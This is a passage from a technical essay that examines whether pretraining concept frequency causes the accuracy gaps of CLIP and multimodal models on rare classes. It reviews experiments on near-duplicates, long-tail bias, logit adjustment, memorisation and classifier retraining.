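| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 70.2% | 44.2% | 26.0 |
| ViT-B-16 | DataComp | 73.5% | 52.9% | 20.6 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | LAION-2B | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| ViT-H-14 | DataComp-DFN | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Udandarao and colleagues plotted "Let It Wag!" scores against ImageNet scores. On the line fitted to the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.58 more points on the rare concepts. The researchers took this as a sign that large models are closing the gap.

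Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" falls from 24.8 points for the smallest network to 16.6 for the largest, which has about 17 times as many parameters. But this probably exaggerates the progress on rare concepts, because wrong labels in ImageNet limit how much a model at 83% can still gain there, while a model at 60% on "Let It Wag!" has plenty of room to improve. The gap also depends on the training data. DataComp was filtered with CLIP to remove badly matched captions, and with the same ViT-B-16 network it gives 8.7 points more than LAION-2B on the rare concepts and 3.3 points more on ImageNet.

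A more basic problem with using the gap to measure the effect of rarity is that some of the 290 rare concepts would be hard for CLIP models even if they were common. Many are birds or aircraft that closely resemble one another, such as the Airbus A300B4 and the A310. People who don't know aircraft would struggle to tell those two apart however many unlabelled photographs they had seen.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) avoids much of this problem by keeping the test and the network fixed and changing only the training data. Liang, Liu and colleagues grouped the training pictures into 50,000 clusters by visual similarity, merging those that were nearly the same. They then drew pictures from each cluster in proportion to c^α, where c is the cluster's size. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, while α = 0 draws equally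 from every cluster. They chose α = 0.2, at which a cluster a thousand times larger than another contributes only about four times as many pictures.

In short training runs, accuracy on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" was 5.1% at α = 2, which favours large clusters even more than random sampling does, 13.4% at α = 1, 20.2% at α = 0.2 and 19.5% at α = 0. In longer runs, a ViT-B/16 model trained on a fixed random half of the data scored 64.5% on ImageNet and 35.5% on "Let It Wag!". With the same amount of training, a version that resampled the clusters and drew a fresh selection of pictures on each pass through the data scored 69.2% and 46.5%, a gain of about 5 points on ImageNet and 11 on "Let It Wag!".

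Even so, a gap of nearly 23 points remained. These were small models trained with little compute, so their scores don't represent the best available in 2026. The largest DataComp-DFN model had already reached 71.9% two years earlier.

### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model usually contains an image network that someone else has already trained, often CLIP's. The model's developers connect this network to a language model and train the combined model on captioned pictures and conversations about pictures. A concept therefore has at least two frequencies that could matter, one in the image network's training data and one in the combined model's.

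In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) counted how often each ImageNet class name appeared in the text of the public data used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B after its image encoder and language model were combined. They also showed the model ImageNet pictures and asked what type of object was in each one. The model was right 82.7% of the time on classes whose names appeared more than 10,000 times, and 3.0% of the time on classes whose names appeared fewer than 10 times.

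This difference is much larger than that of any CLIP model in the earlier table. The link between frequency and accuracy also appears without binning. Across the 1,000 individual ImageNet classes, the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking by frequency with the ranking by accuracy, was 0.76. It was 0.69 on Caltech101, a smaller collection of everyday objects, and 0.40 on a set of 102 flower species. The Pearson correlation on ImageNet was only 0.35, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues used raw counts rather than logarithms.

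When LLaVA's image network was used on its own as an ordinary CLIP classifier, its accuracy showed no such relation to the LLaVA counts (the Spearman correlation was −0.13). Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the numbers in LLaVA's last layer. It identified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while LLaVA's own written answers were right for 22.8%. LLaVA's last layer still held most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the model had been trained on too few examples that connected those pictures with their names.

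When Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA further on ImageNet's labelled pictures, its accuracy rose to 85.7% and no longer correlated with the original counts. On three other datasets, training on captions that mentioned the class name worked nearly as well as training on plain labels. On the flower dataset, accuracy was 92.0% with captions and 97.6% with labels. This supports measuring a concept's frequency by counting the captions that name it, at least for this kind of model.

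The 3.0% understates what the model recognized, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the class name, so "a snake" was wrong for a night snake. Accepting the synonyms that ImageNet lists raised LLaVA's overall score by only 1.8 points, but "a snake" would still be wrong, because "snake" isn't a synonym of "night snake". Part of the relation between frequency and accuracy must therefore come from which names the model tends to write, since common names are often general.

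The correlation of −0.13 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that concept frequencies are similar across web datasets. If they are, and CLIP is better at frequent concepts, then CLIP's accuracy should rise at least a little with the LLaVA counts, but on ImageNet it didn't. LLaVA's training data is small and partly made up of curated conversations, so its counts may differ from those of the web. Or the link between frequency and accuracy for CLIP may be too weak to see in single classes and appear only in averages over many classes.

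LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can recognise. The emotion recognition results for two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, are consistent with the LLaVA results but are much weaker evidence. Repeating the LLaVA test on a current model would require access to that model's training data.

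## Is frequency the cause, or does it stand in for something else?

The curves of accuracy against frequency only show correlations. Nobody assigned the counts at random. They depend on what people photograph and write about, and popular subjects may suit a model for other reasons:

- A common concept is more likely to have near-copies of the test pictures in the training data.
- Common things may be easier to recognise by sight, as a stop sign is with its fixed shape and colours.
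- Common things may have clearer names. "Jellyfish" tells a model more than "A310".
- Tests may set common things against fewer lookalikes. A dog among ten everyday objects stands out more than a kingbird among hundreds of other birds.

### Near-copies of the test pictures

Near-copies and frequency overlap as explanations, because higher frequency produces more near-copies. For example, adding random pictures of night snakes to a training set raises the chance that one of them resembles a given test picture. Near-copies might therefore be how frequency helps, and we'd like to know whether pictures that aren't near-copies help too.

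Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how closely each test picture t resembled its nearest match in the training data D:

s(t) = max cos(v(t), v(x)), over all pictures x in D

Here v(t) and v(x) are the vectors that a CLIP model assigns to the pictures, and the cosine is 1 when they point the same way. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of drawings of ImageNet's classes, CLIP's accuracy rose from 35% when the nearest match was distant (s = 0.38) to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate. But odd or clumsy drawings could also produce this pattern, since they would resemble few other pictures and be hard to recognise.

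Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its duplicates and near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test, they deleted every web picture that was more similar to a test picture than any ImageNet training picture was, and trained CLIP from scratch.

| Test | Pictures deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
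| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet validation pictures | 0.4 million | 68.7% | 68.6% |

Accuracy changed by less than half a point on three further tests. Networks trained on only ImageNet that do equally well on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage there.

The tiny drop on the validation pictures is less informative because ImageNet's training set already contains near-duplicates of 2.7% of them, and those stayed in. The experiment also measured CLIP's average score, and near-copies could have little effect on the average while still explaining some of the difference between common and rare concepts.

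### Removing 50 million similar pictures

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether the link between frequency and accuracy comes from training pictures that resemble the test pictures. They deleted the 50 million pictures in LAION-200M most similar to the test pictures, trained a CLIP model on the remaining 150 million and recounted the concepts in that smaller set. The model did substantially worse overall, but its accuracy still rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of concept frequency.

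This rules out little more than the simplest version of the near-copy explanation, in which the trend would vanish along with the closest matches to ImageNet. Udandarao and colleagues describe the deleted pictures in the main text as those most similar to the test sets, but they explain in the appendix that they used only ImageNet's validation pictures for the ranking. The trend also includes results from many other tests, so near-copies of the bird and aircraft pictures in those tests, for example, may well have survived.

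Deleting the training pictures that most closely match the test pictures also doesn't leave common and rare concepts with equally close matches. Suppose (with invented numbers) that every match above a similarity of 0.85 is deleted. A concept with a million training pictures will probably still have plenty of matches at 0.84, while the nearest match for a concept with thirty may be at 0.6. Similarity would still rise with frequency, but only up to 0.85. A stricter control would compare common and rare concepts whose test pictures have equally close matches.

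The fall in overall accuracy is also hard to interpret. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that deletions this large aren't very specific to the test pictures. Many of the 50 million deleted pictures must have been ordinary pictures of ImageNet's concepts, so the deletion lowered those concepts' counts as well as removing near-copies of the test pictures.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on pictures containing combinations of objects that never occurred together in the pretraining data, which should exclude near-copies of the whole scene. The frequencies of the individual objects still predicted CLIP's performance accurately. This makes it hard to attribute the whole relationship between frequency and performance to near-copies, though the training data could still contain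 close matches for each object separately.

### Thirty million synthetic pairs

The same concepts tend to be common across web datasets, so repeating the analysis on another one wouldn't separate the effect of frequency from that of whatever makes a subject popular online. Udandarao and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions with a different distribution of concepts. Accuracy again rose log-linearly with frequency.

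This result counts against explanations that depend on real web pages, such as better captions or better photographs for popular subjects. If the concept counts in SynthCI-30M are very different from those on the web, the result also counts against explanations based on visual ease or clear names, because easy concepts would no longer be the frequent ones. The size of that difference is hard to judge, because Udandarao and colleagues report how strongly concept frequencies correlate between their web datasets but don't include SynthCI-30M in the comparison.

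Some of the synthetic pictures may also be wrong. The software that drew them presumably learned from web images, and image generators draw rare concepts badly. Udandarao and colleagues, for example, show Stable Diffusion models failing to draw an ocarina. If a rare concept in the synthetic data also tends to be one that the generator can't draw, its low accuracy may come from wrong pictures. A ViT-B-16 network trained on all 30 million synthetic pairs scored 30.7% on ImageNet, while the same network trained on less than half as many web pairs, from CC-12M, scored 37.4%.

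### What averaging hides

Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over many concepts of similar frequency before calculating correlations. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, instead correlated frequency with accuracy across individual ImageNet classes. The correlation was weak for CLIP, weaker than for supervised classifiers, and shrank as the training data grew. They conclude that imbalance in the data may not be the main cause of CLIP's failures.

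The two findings are compatible, because averaging removes most of the scatter between single classes. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that accuracy rises by 8 points per tenfold increase in frequency, that log₁₀ frequency has a standard deviation of 1 across classes, and that single classes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation is then about 0.37 across single classes but 0.97 across averages of 100 classes. Frequency accounts for about 14% of the variance between single classes and 94% of the variance between the averages, although nothing about the model has changed. (Mayilvahanan and colleagues also averaged accuracy within narrow bands of similarity, so their plots need the same caution.)

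A correlation of 0.37 can still occur with a large effect. In this example, a class with a thousand times as many pictures would score 24 points higher on average. Errors in the counts would also weaken the correlation across individual classes, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their simple, rule-based counts are prone to them.

Averaging has a worse drawback for the question of cause, because it smooths away differences unrelated to frequency but keeps those that vary with it. Suppose frequency has no effect on accuracy. Each class instead has an "ease" score, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with log₁₀ frequency, and each unit of ease adds 10 points of accuracy. If the remaining scatter is about 19 points, average accuracy again rises by 8 points per tenfold increase in frequency, and the correlations are again 0.37 and 0.97. The plots would look the same,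 even though adding pictures of night snakes would not improve recognition of them.

### Ease, names and lookalikes

Classes differ in difficulty even at equal frequency. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, has 5,000 training examples for each of ten classes. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), a network trained in the ordinary way recognised 91.4% of the automobiles but only 62.5% of the cats. In measurements of CLIP models, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points with each tenfold increase in frequency. At that rate, a gap of 29 points would correspond to three to five tenfold increases. Difficulty can therefore outweigh frequency in a single class, which fits the observation in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) that some rare classes are recognised more accurately than common ones.

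Differences in difficulty could create the log-linear trend only if common concepts also tend to be easier. To check this, one could fit a regression that includes both:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ frequency + d · difficulty

If adding difficulty to the regression left b about the same, difficulty would be a poor explanation of the trend. Nobody seems to have run this regression for CLIP.

The closest evidence on this question comes from an experiment in *Beyond Static Costs* (2026) on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. It measures difficulty by entropy, which is how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the ten possible answers. Entropy during training had a rank correlation of −0.94 with final accuracy, which *Beyond Static Costs* interprets as evidence of intrinsic difficulty, independent of class size. I doubt that, because a network will be less certain about a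 class if it was trained on few examples of it, and uncertainty is closely related to making errors anyway.

The paper calls airplanes and cars visually simple and horses complex, but airplanes and cars are also the two most common classes in the usual version of this dataset. With equal-sized classes, the network from *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* did slightly better on horses (79.0%) than on airplanes (76.5%). The networks differ and the gap is small, but the result hardly suggests that horses are intrinsically harder. A classifier trained on equal numbers of examples of each class would measure difficulty more cleanly.

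Unclear names can explain only part of the effect of frequency, because supervised classifiers need more examples too, and they learn from numbered labels, so the wording of class names makes no difference. For CLIP, names can also make common concepts harder to recognize, since everyday words such as "bar" and "wave" have several meanings. Some naming problems have nothing to do with frequency. Wen and colleagues mention that ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and no amount of data would settle which one a picture belongs to.

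Lookalikes seem to matter more than frequency. Van Horn and Perona trained a bird classifier on 10 pictures of each of 1,000 species, then tested it on ten of those species. The same network, given the same pictures, was right 24.7% of the time when it could choose among all 1,000 species and 66.6% of the time when it could choose only among the ten. Wen and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs separated even their worst classes well from most others, and mainly confused them with a few close neighbours.

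This matters for the curves of Udandarao and colleagues because they combined datasets with very different lists of possible answers. In CIFAR-10, a model chooses among ten everyday things, such as dogs and trucks, while in the bird datasets it chooses among hundreds of species, many of them rare on the web. Part of the trend could arise because the rare concepts have harder tests. The accuracy gap between common and rare classes within ImageNet is not affected by differences in list length, though some ImageNet classes still have far more lookalikes than others.

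### Changing the counts and retraining

The best way to isolate frequency is to choose some classes, change how many examples they have, and train the model again. Van Horn and Perona did this with ten bird species and kept the other 990 species at 10 pictures each.

| Training pictures for each of the ten species | Accuracy on the ten | Accuracy on the other 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% | 33.2% |
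| 100 | 61.3% | 33.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.3% | 34.2% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 34.8% |

The species, the test pictures and the list of possible answers stayed the same, so how easy the species are to recognize by sight, their names and their lookalikes can't explain the rise from 24.7% to 94.7%. The growth of the training set as a whole can't explain it either, because the other 990 species hardly improved. The ten species were also harder than average at the start.

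Some of the gain may come from the network predicting the ten species more often once they dominated its training data. When Van Horn and Perona gave all 1,000 species 100 pictures each, accuracy on the ten was 55.7%, compared with 61.3% when they dominated. Even at the lower figure, the first tenfold increase in pictures raised accuracy by 31 points.

*Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) describes a similar experiment in the opposite direction, which cut one CIFAR-10 class from 5,000 pictures to 100, in steps of 100, while keeping the other nine at 5,000 each. Accuracy on the shrinking class fell linearly with the number of pictures at first, but the relationship stopped being linear when few were left. In a companion experiment, the class stayed at 100 pictures while the other nine grew from 100 to 5,000 each. Its accuracy did not obviously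 decline, so the class's own count mattered much more than its share of the data. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) likewise reports that changing how well the training set represented cats drastically affected accuracy on cats.

There is less direct evidence for CLIP. Wen and colleagues took ImageNet-Captions, about 450,000 ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr text, and cut the tail classes to one example or none. CLIP models trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. Models did much better when they used the text network of a CLIP model already trained on a large web collection. That text network had learned from pictures of the missing concepts, so the result doesn't show that frequency is unimportant.

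In another experiment, Wen and colleagues drew two training sets of 450,000 image-text pairs from LAION, using only ImageNet's classes. One set kept the extreme imbalance of the web, and the other copied the milder class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions. The model trained on the more imbalanced set was more biased towards common classes. Here too, the researchers changed the frequencies themselves, though for all the classes at once. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on rare concepts by drawing more evenly from clusters of similar pictures, which also suggests that frequency itself has an effect.

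No one seems to have run the bird experiment at web scale, probably because training a single model at that scale takes days or weeks. The experiment would involve choosing several hundred concepts, assigning each a count at random, editing a collection of hundreds of millions of image-text pairs to match, and training CLIP on the result. Because the counts would be random, frequency would have no systematic relation to how easy the concepts are to recognize, their names or their lookalikes.

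### How strong is the causal claim?

The evidence that frequency is a cause is strong for supervised classifiers. Adding pictures of a class makes the network better at recognising it, and the effect is large when there are few to begin with. Frequency is very probably a cause for CLIP too, given the small retraining experiments and the fact that the trend held in both of Udandarao and colleagues' controls. The subtitle of their paper, "Pretraining Concept Frequency Determines Multimodal Model Performance", is too strong, since most of the variation between individual classes appears to come from something else.

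The size of the effect for CLIP is much less certain. If common concepts are easier or have fewer lookalikes in the tests, the measured slope of 6 to 10 points per tenfold increase is too steep. Counting errors, however, flatten the slope. The slope also need not be constant, since the birds gained 37, 28 and 5 points from three successive tenfold increases. The slope of a CLIP curve is therefore at best a rough guide to how much ten times as many pictures of one rare concept would help.

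## Why do models learn rare classes worse?

Models learn rare classes worse for two reasons. A classifier trained on unequal numbers of pictures per class becomes biased towards the common classes, so it may pick one of them even when a picture looks more like a rare class. The few training pictures of a rare class also show only part of how it can look, so a new picture may not resemble any of them. A simple formula can correct most of the bias, but it can't supply information missing from the training pictures.

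### A bias towards common classes

Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures of hognose snakes and 100 of night snakes (the numbers are invented). A certain pattern of blotches on the neck shows in 1% of the hognose pictures and 20% of the night snake pictures. The pattern is evidence for a night snake because it is 20 times as common in night snake pictures. But it appears in 100 hognose pictures and only 20 night snake pictures, so a classifier trained on this set will favour the hognose snake by 5 to 1.

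Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let π_y be the share of training pictures that belong to class y, and let P(x | y) be the probability of picture x among pictures of that class. Then

P(y | x) = P(x | y) · π_y / P(x)

Dividing the formula for one class by the formula for the other removes P(x):

P(hognose | x) / P(night | x) = [P(x | hognose) / P(x | night)] · [π_hognose / π_night] = (1/20) · 100 = 5

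Ordinary training pushes a network's output probabilities towards P(y | x) in the training data, which depends on how common each class is there. These probabilities would be appropriate if new pictures came in the same proportions, and "hognose snake" would then be right five times out of six. But a test such as ImageNet's has the same number of pictures for every class, and there "night snake" would be right 20 times out of 21.

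If the neck pattern is the only difference the classifier can detect, it will never answer "night snake", because a picture without the pattern is even more likely to show a hognose snake than a picture with it. The classifier will score 99% on a set of pictures with the same class proportions as the training data, but 0% on the night snakes.

Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, show how the bias can enter the network's weights. They consider a simplified starting point, at which the network gives every class the same probability and every picture has the same features. Since each training picture raises the score of its own class and lowers the others, the net push on the weights of class c is proportional to

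C · N_c − N

where C is the number of classes, N_c the number of pictures of class c and N the total number of pictures. A class with more pictures than average gets a push upwards, and a class with fewer gets a push downwards. For the two snakes, the values are +9,900 and −9,900. This describes only the first step of training, since later pushes depend on which pictures the network still gets wrong.

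### Correcting the bias

Researchers call the network's scores, before their conversion into probabilities, logits. In a well-trained network, the logit of class y is roughly

z_y = log P(x | y) + log π_y + a constant shared by all classes

Menon and colleagues proposed in 2021 to subtract the frequency term, a method they named logit adjustment:

adjusted z_y = z_y − τ · log π_y

Setting τ = 1 removes the whole term. In the snake example, the hognose snake leads by log 5 ≈ 1.61 (in natural logarithms). Subtracting its frequency advantage of log 100 ≈ 4.61 leaves it trailing by log 20 ≈ 3.00. The classifier then predicts "night snake" whenever it detects the neck pattern.

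The classifier recognises 20% of the night snakes, up from none, and 99% of the hognose snakes, down from 100%. Average accuracy over the two classes rises from 50% to 59.5%, while accuracy on pictures with the same class proportions as the training data falls from 99.0% to 98.2%. The classifier still gets the other 80% of the night snakes wrong because it can't detect anything that distinguishes them from hognose snakes.

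According to *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), the most common species in that contest's data had 6,472 pictures and the least common had 5. A classifier trained on this data in the ordinary way would favour the most common species over the least common by about 1,300 to 1 before taking the picture into account.

The correction can also be made during training. The training algorithm adds τ · log π_y to each score when it calculates the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the finished classifier omits the term. Because the added term already accounts for the class frequencies, the network's own scores depend less on them. With τ = 1, this is identical to Balanced Softmax, a widely used method from 2020.

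In theory, τ = 1 is the right value. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) notes that Menon and colleagues proved that logit adjustment is Fisher consistent for the average error per class, so with unlimited data it would produce the classifier with the lowest such error. Zhu and colleagues found that with real, limited data, another value gave higher average accuracy on most of their test datasets.

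One reason may be that a network's actual bias doesn't exactly match the class counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) describes a correction based on the average probability that the model gives each class, measured over pictures with the same class proportions as the test set. In twelve comparisons, adding the correction to methods already designed for unequal classes raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the bias those methods left was apparently small.

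### Too few pictures to cover a class

Logit adjustment assumes that a class's training pictures are distributed like its test pictures. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a few examples can't ensure this. Suppose a class has 20 equally common subtypes, and a network recognises only the subtypes that were in its training data. It will miss an average of 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the subtypes if it has five training pictures, and 0.6% if it has 100.

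Zhu and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet. The network had high accuracy on the common classes for both training and test pictures. On the rare classes, it was less accurate even on the training pictures, and its accuracy on the test pictures was only about half its accuracy on the training pictures.

The frequency bias probably contributes to that second drop too, although the drop looks like a result of poor coverage. Suppose a network has fitted a training picture so closely that the evidence favors the rare class by 1,000 to 1. The network then picks the rare class even over one that is 100 times as common. A new picture that is less like the training examples may provide evidence of only 20 to 1, and the network then picks the common class. The bias therefore causes errors mostly when the evidence is weak, as it is when the training examples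 don't cover the class well.

### Why memorising single pictures can help

Common classes also have rare subtypes, such as the articulated bus. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when the data has a long tail of rare subtypes, a model must memorise single examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Memorising an example here means fitting its label even though the rest of the data gives no reason for that label.

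Suppose exactly one picture in the training set shows an articulated bus. The network can't infer that picture's label from similar pictures, because there aren't any. The picture might represent a real subtype, or it might be an outlier or a labelling error, and the training data isn't enough to tell which.

When a training picture is unlike any other, memorising it is the better bet. If it represents a subtype that makes up 1/n of all pictures, memorising it will help with about 1/n of future pictures. If it is an outlier, memorising it will do little harm, since hardly any future picture will resemble it. But fitting a wrong label in the middle of a common subtype can make the model worse, because many similar pictures contradict that label.

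A gain of 1/n is tiny, but in a long-tailed collection there are many such gains. Say a training set has 50,000 pictures and there are 10,000 subtypes that each make up 1/50,000 of the data, or 20% of it together. About 37% of these subtypes, or 3,679, will appear exactly once in the training set. If the network learns nothing from single examples, it loses 3,679/50,000, or 7.4 percentage points of accuracy. (Another 37% of the subtypes won't appear at all, so memorising can't help with those.)

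### Testing the argument

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real networks. They defined the memorisation of a training picture i as

mem(i) = P(the model labels i correctly, if i was in the training set) − P(the model labels i correctly, if it wasn't)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, which vary because training involves random choices. The influence of a training picture on a test picture is defined the same way, except that the model has to label the test picture.

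Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training pictures, because removing one picture at a time and retraining would take millions of runs. For any given picture, they could compare the about 600 networks that had never trained on it with the other 1,400. They did the same with 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

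About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised pictures include mislabelled ones, which can't have helped accuracy much.

The theory also predicts that many test pictures each depend on a single training picture. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

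| Dataset | Pairs | Test pictures affected | Share of test set | Affected by one training picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed the training pictures in these pairs from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of them, and trained again. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test pictures, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the removed pictures had helped almost exclusively with test pictures that looked like them, as the theory predicts.

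Training pictures that raised accuracy on a test picture by more than 40 points were almost always near-duplicates of it or from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the influences were smaller, and those pairs were mostly separate photographs of similar things.

These collections have plenty of pictures in every class, so the experiment is about rare subtypes and provides less evidence about rare classes. Extending the result to rare classes seems natural, though, because if a class has only five training pictures, each may be the only example of its subtype. Feldman and Zhang also expect limits on memorisation to hurt under-represented groups most.

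### Why CLIP depends less on frequency

Wen and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy depends less on class frequency than a supervised classifier's does. They also counted how often models predicted each class, which measures bias more directly than accuracy does. For the CLIP models they examined, these counts were nearly unrelated to the class frequencies.

Wen and colleagues attribute part of this to how CLIP trains. A supervised classifier compares every picture with every class on its list, while CLIP compares it only with the texts in the same batch (the examples in one training step). When they trained CLIP on captioned ImageNet pictures in batches of 1,024, a batch contained about 600 of the 1,000 classes. They think a rare class therefore competes with fewer of the common ones.

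Bayes' rule suggests a further reason. In supervised training, the night snake is a wrong answer for every one of the 10,000 hognose pictures and the right answer for only 100 pictures. In CLIP's training, a text about night snakes is seldom the right answer, but it is also seldom in the batch as a wrong one. True pairs of picture x and text y occur in proportion to P(x, y), while mismatched pairs occur in proportion to P(x) · P(y). The ratio is

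P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) = P(x | y) / P(x)

and the frequency of the text has cancelled out. With unlimited data, CLIP's similarity scores would approach the logarithm of this ratio, plus a constant. The training method would then have the same effect as logit adjustment, without anyone having to count the classes.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the limited choice of classes matters by applying it to a supervised classifier. At each training step, the classifier chose only among the classes present in the batch. If there were too few, others were added at random, with frequent classes more likely to be drawn. A list of about 100 classes worked best. It reduced the bias to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that only name the class, and improved accuracy. Shorter lists reduced the bias further. Drawing the extra classes with equal probability worked slightly less well.

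CLIP also became less dependent on class frequency, and more accurate, as captions became more informative. Wen and colleagues found this by comparing captions that only named the class with the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. A caption that only says "night snake" works like a class label, while one that mentions a brown snake on a desert road also connects the picture with words from thousands of other captions.

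More data had a similar effect. Wen and colleagues trained CLIP on random portions of a set of 3.26 million image-text pairs, from 1/32 of it to all of it. As the amount of data grew, accuracy rose and its correlation with class frequency fell. Pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes also helped, though a supervised classifier can't use those pictures unless someone adds labels for them.

CLIP can still do worse on rare classes, but its accuracy varies widely among them. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M. A CLIP model trained on that dataset scored at least 50% on 12 of them. It scored 72% on the potter's wheel and 6% on the curly-coated retriever, though each had one matching caption. It scored 48% on the Kuvasz, a white Hungarian dog breed with no matching captions. The search may have missed some captions, or the model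 may have learned enough from other white dogs.

Multimodal language models may lack this protection. They write answers by choosing each piece of text from their whole vocabulary, which resembles supervised classification more than CLIP's matching. Wen and colleagues suggest that generative models may be more prone to frequency bias for a reason like this. Consistent with this, LLaVA's accuracy was strongly linked to class frequency, although its image network showed no such link.

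### The last layer or the features?

A classifier's last layer turns the features computed by the rest of the network into class scores. If the bias is mostly in that layer, retraining it alone should recover much of the lost accuracy. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, using ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, a similar collection of scenes. They trained networks in the ordinary way or with Balanced Softmax, then froze the features and retrained the last layer on batches in which all classes were equally likely to appear.

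The table shows the average of three runs. "Common" classes are those with the most training pictures, and "rare" classes are those with the fewest. The table leaves out a middle group.

| Dataset | Training | Common | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | ordinary | 68.8% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | ordinary, last layer retrained | 65.2% | 32.5% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 63.6% | 38.2% | 51.0% |
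| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax, last layer retrained | 54.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% |
| Places-LT | ordinary | 39.2% | 6.6% | 21.4% |
| Places-LT | ordinary, last layer retrained | 39.0% | 13.7% | 25.9% |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 36.8% | 18.6% | 27.6% |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax, last layer retrained | 26.2% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

The second row for each dataset gives the clearest evidence about the last layer, because the features come from ordinary training. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on rare classes by 10 points on ImageNet-LT and 7 on Places-LT, and average accuracy rose too. The gap between common and rare classes shrank by about 30% on ImageNet-LT and 23% on Places-LT.

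The highest scores on rare classes, in the last row for each dataset, seem to come partly from correcting for frequency twice. The balanced batches already remove the advantage of common classes, but Terven and colleagues also kept the Balanced Softmax term for the original, unequal counts. In the snake example, perfect training with both corrections would favour the night snake by 2,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Real training would stop well short of that, but the scores would still be skewed towards rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, the retraining raised the score on rare classes by 7 points but lowered it on common ones by 9, and the average fell. On Places-LT, the rare classes ended up with higher scores than the common ones. Terven and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other losses for the retraining step.

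A small gap between common and rare classes doesn't prove that the features are good, since a strong enough bias towards rare classes would close any gap. We also can't attribute the whole remaining gap to the features, because the retrained last layer still learned from the same few pictures. A better test would keep the features fixed and train the last layer on plenty of new pictures of the rare classes.

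Other experiments do suggest that the features are a cause. Wen and colleagues removed all pictures of 50 classes from a supervised classifier's training set and used CLIP's text vectors as its last layer, which gave it a good representation of each missing class. This alone helped with only a few of those classes. The classifier became much better at recognizing the missing classes when the researchers also limited the classes it could choose from during training, which changed how its features developed.

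Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation also happens mostly in the features. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features and trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the pictures. Only 38 training pictures had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Leaving a picture out of the last layer's training hardly mattered once the features had learned from it. A new last layer probably can't make up for features that never learned a subtype.

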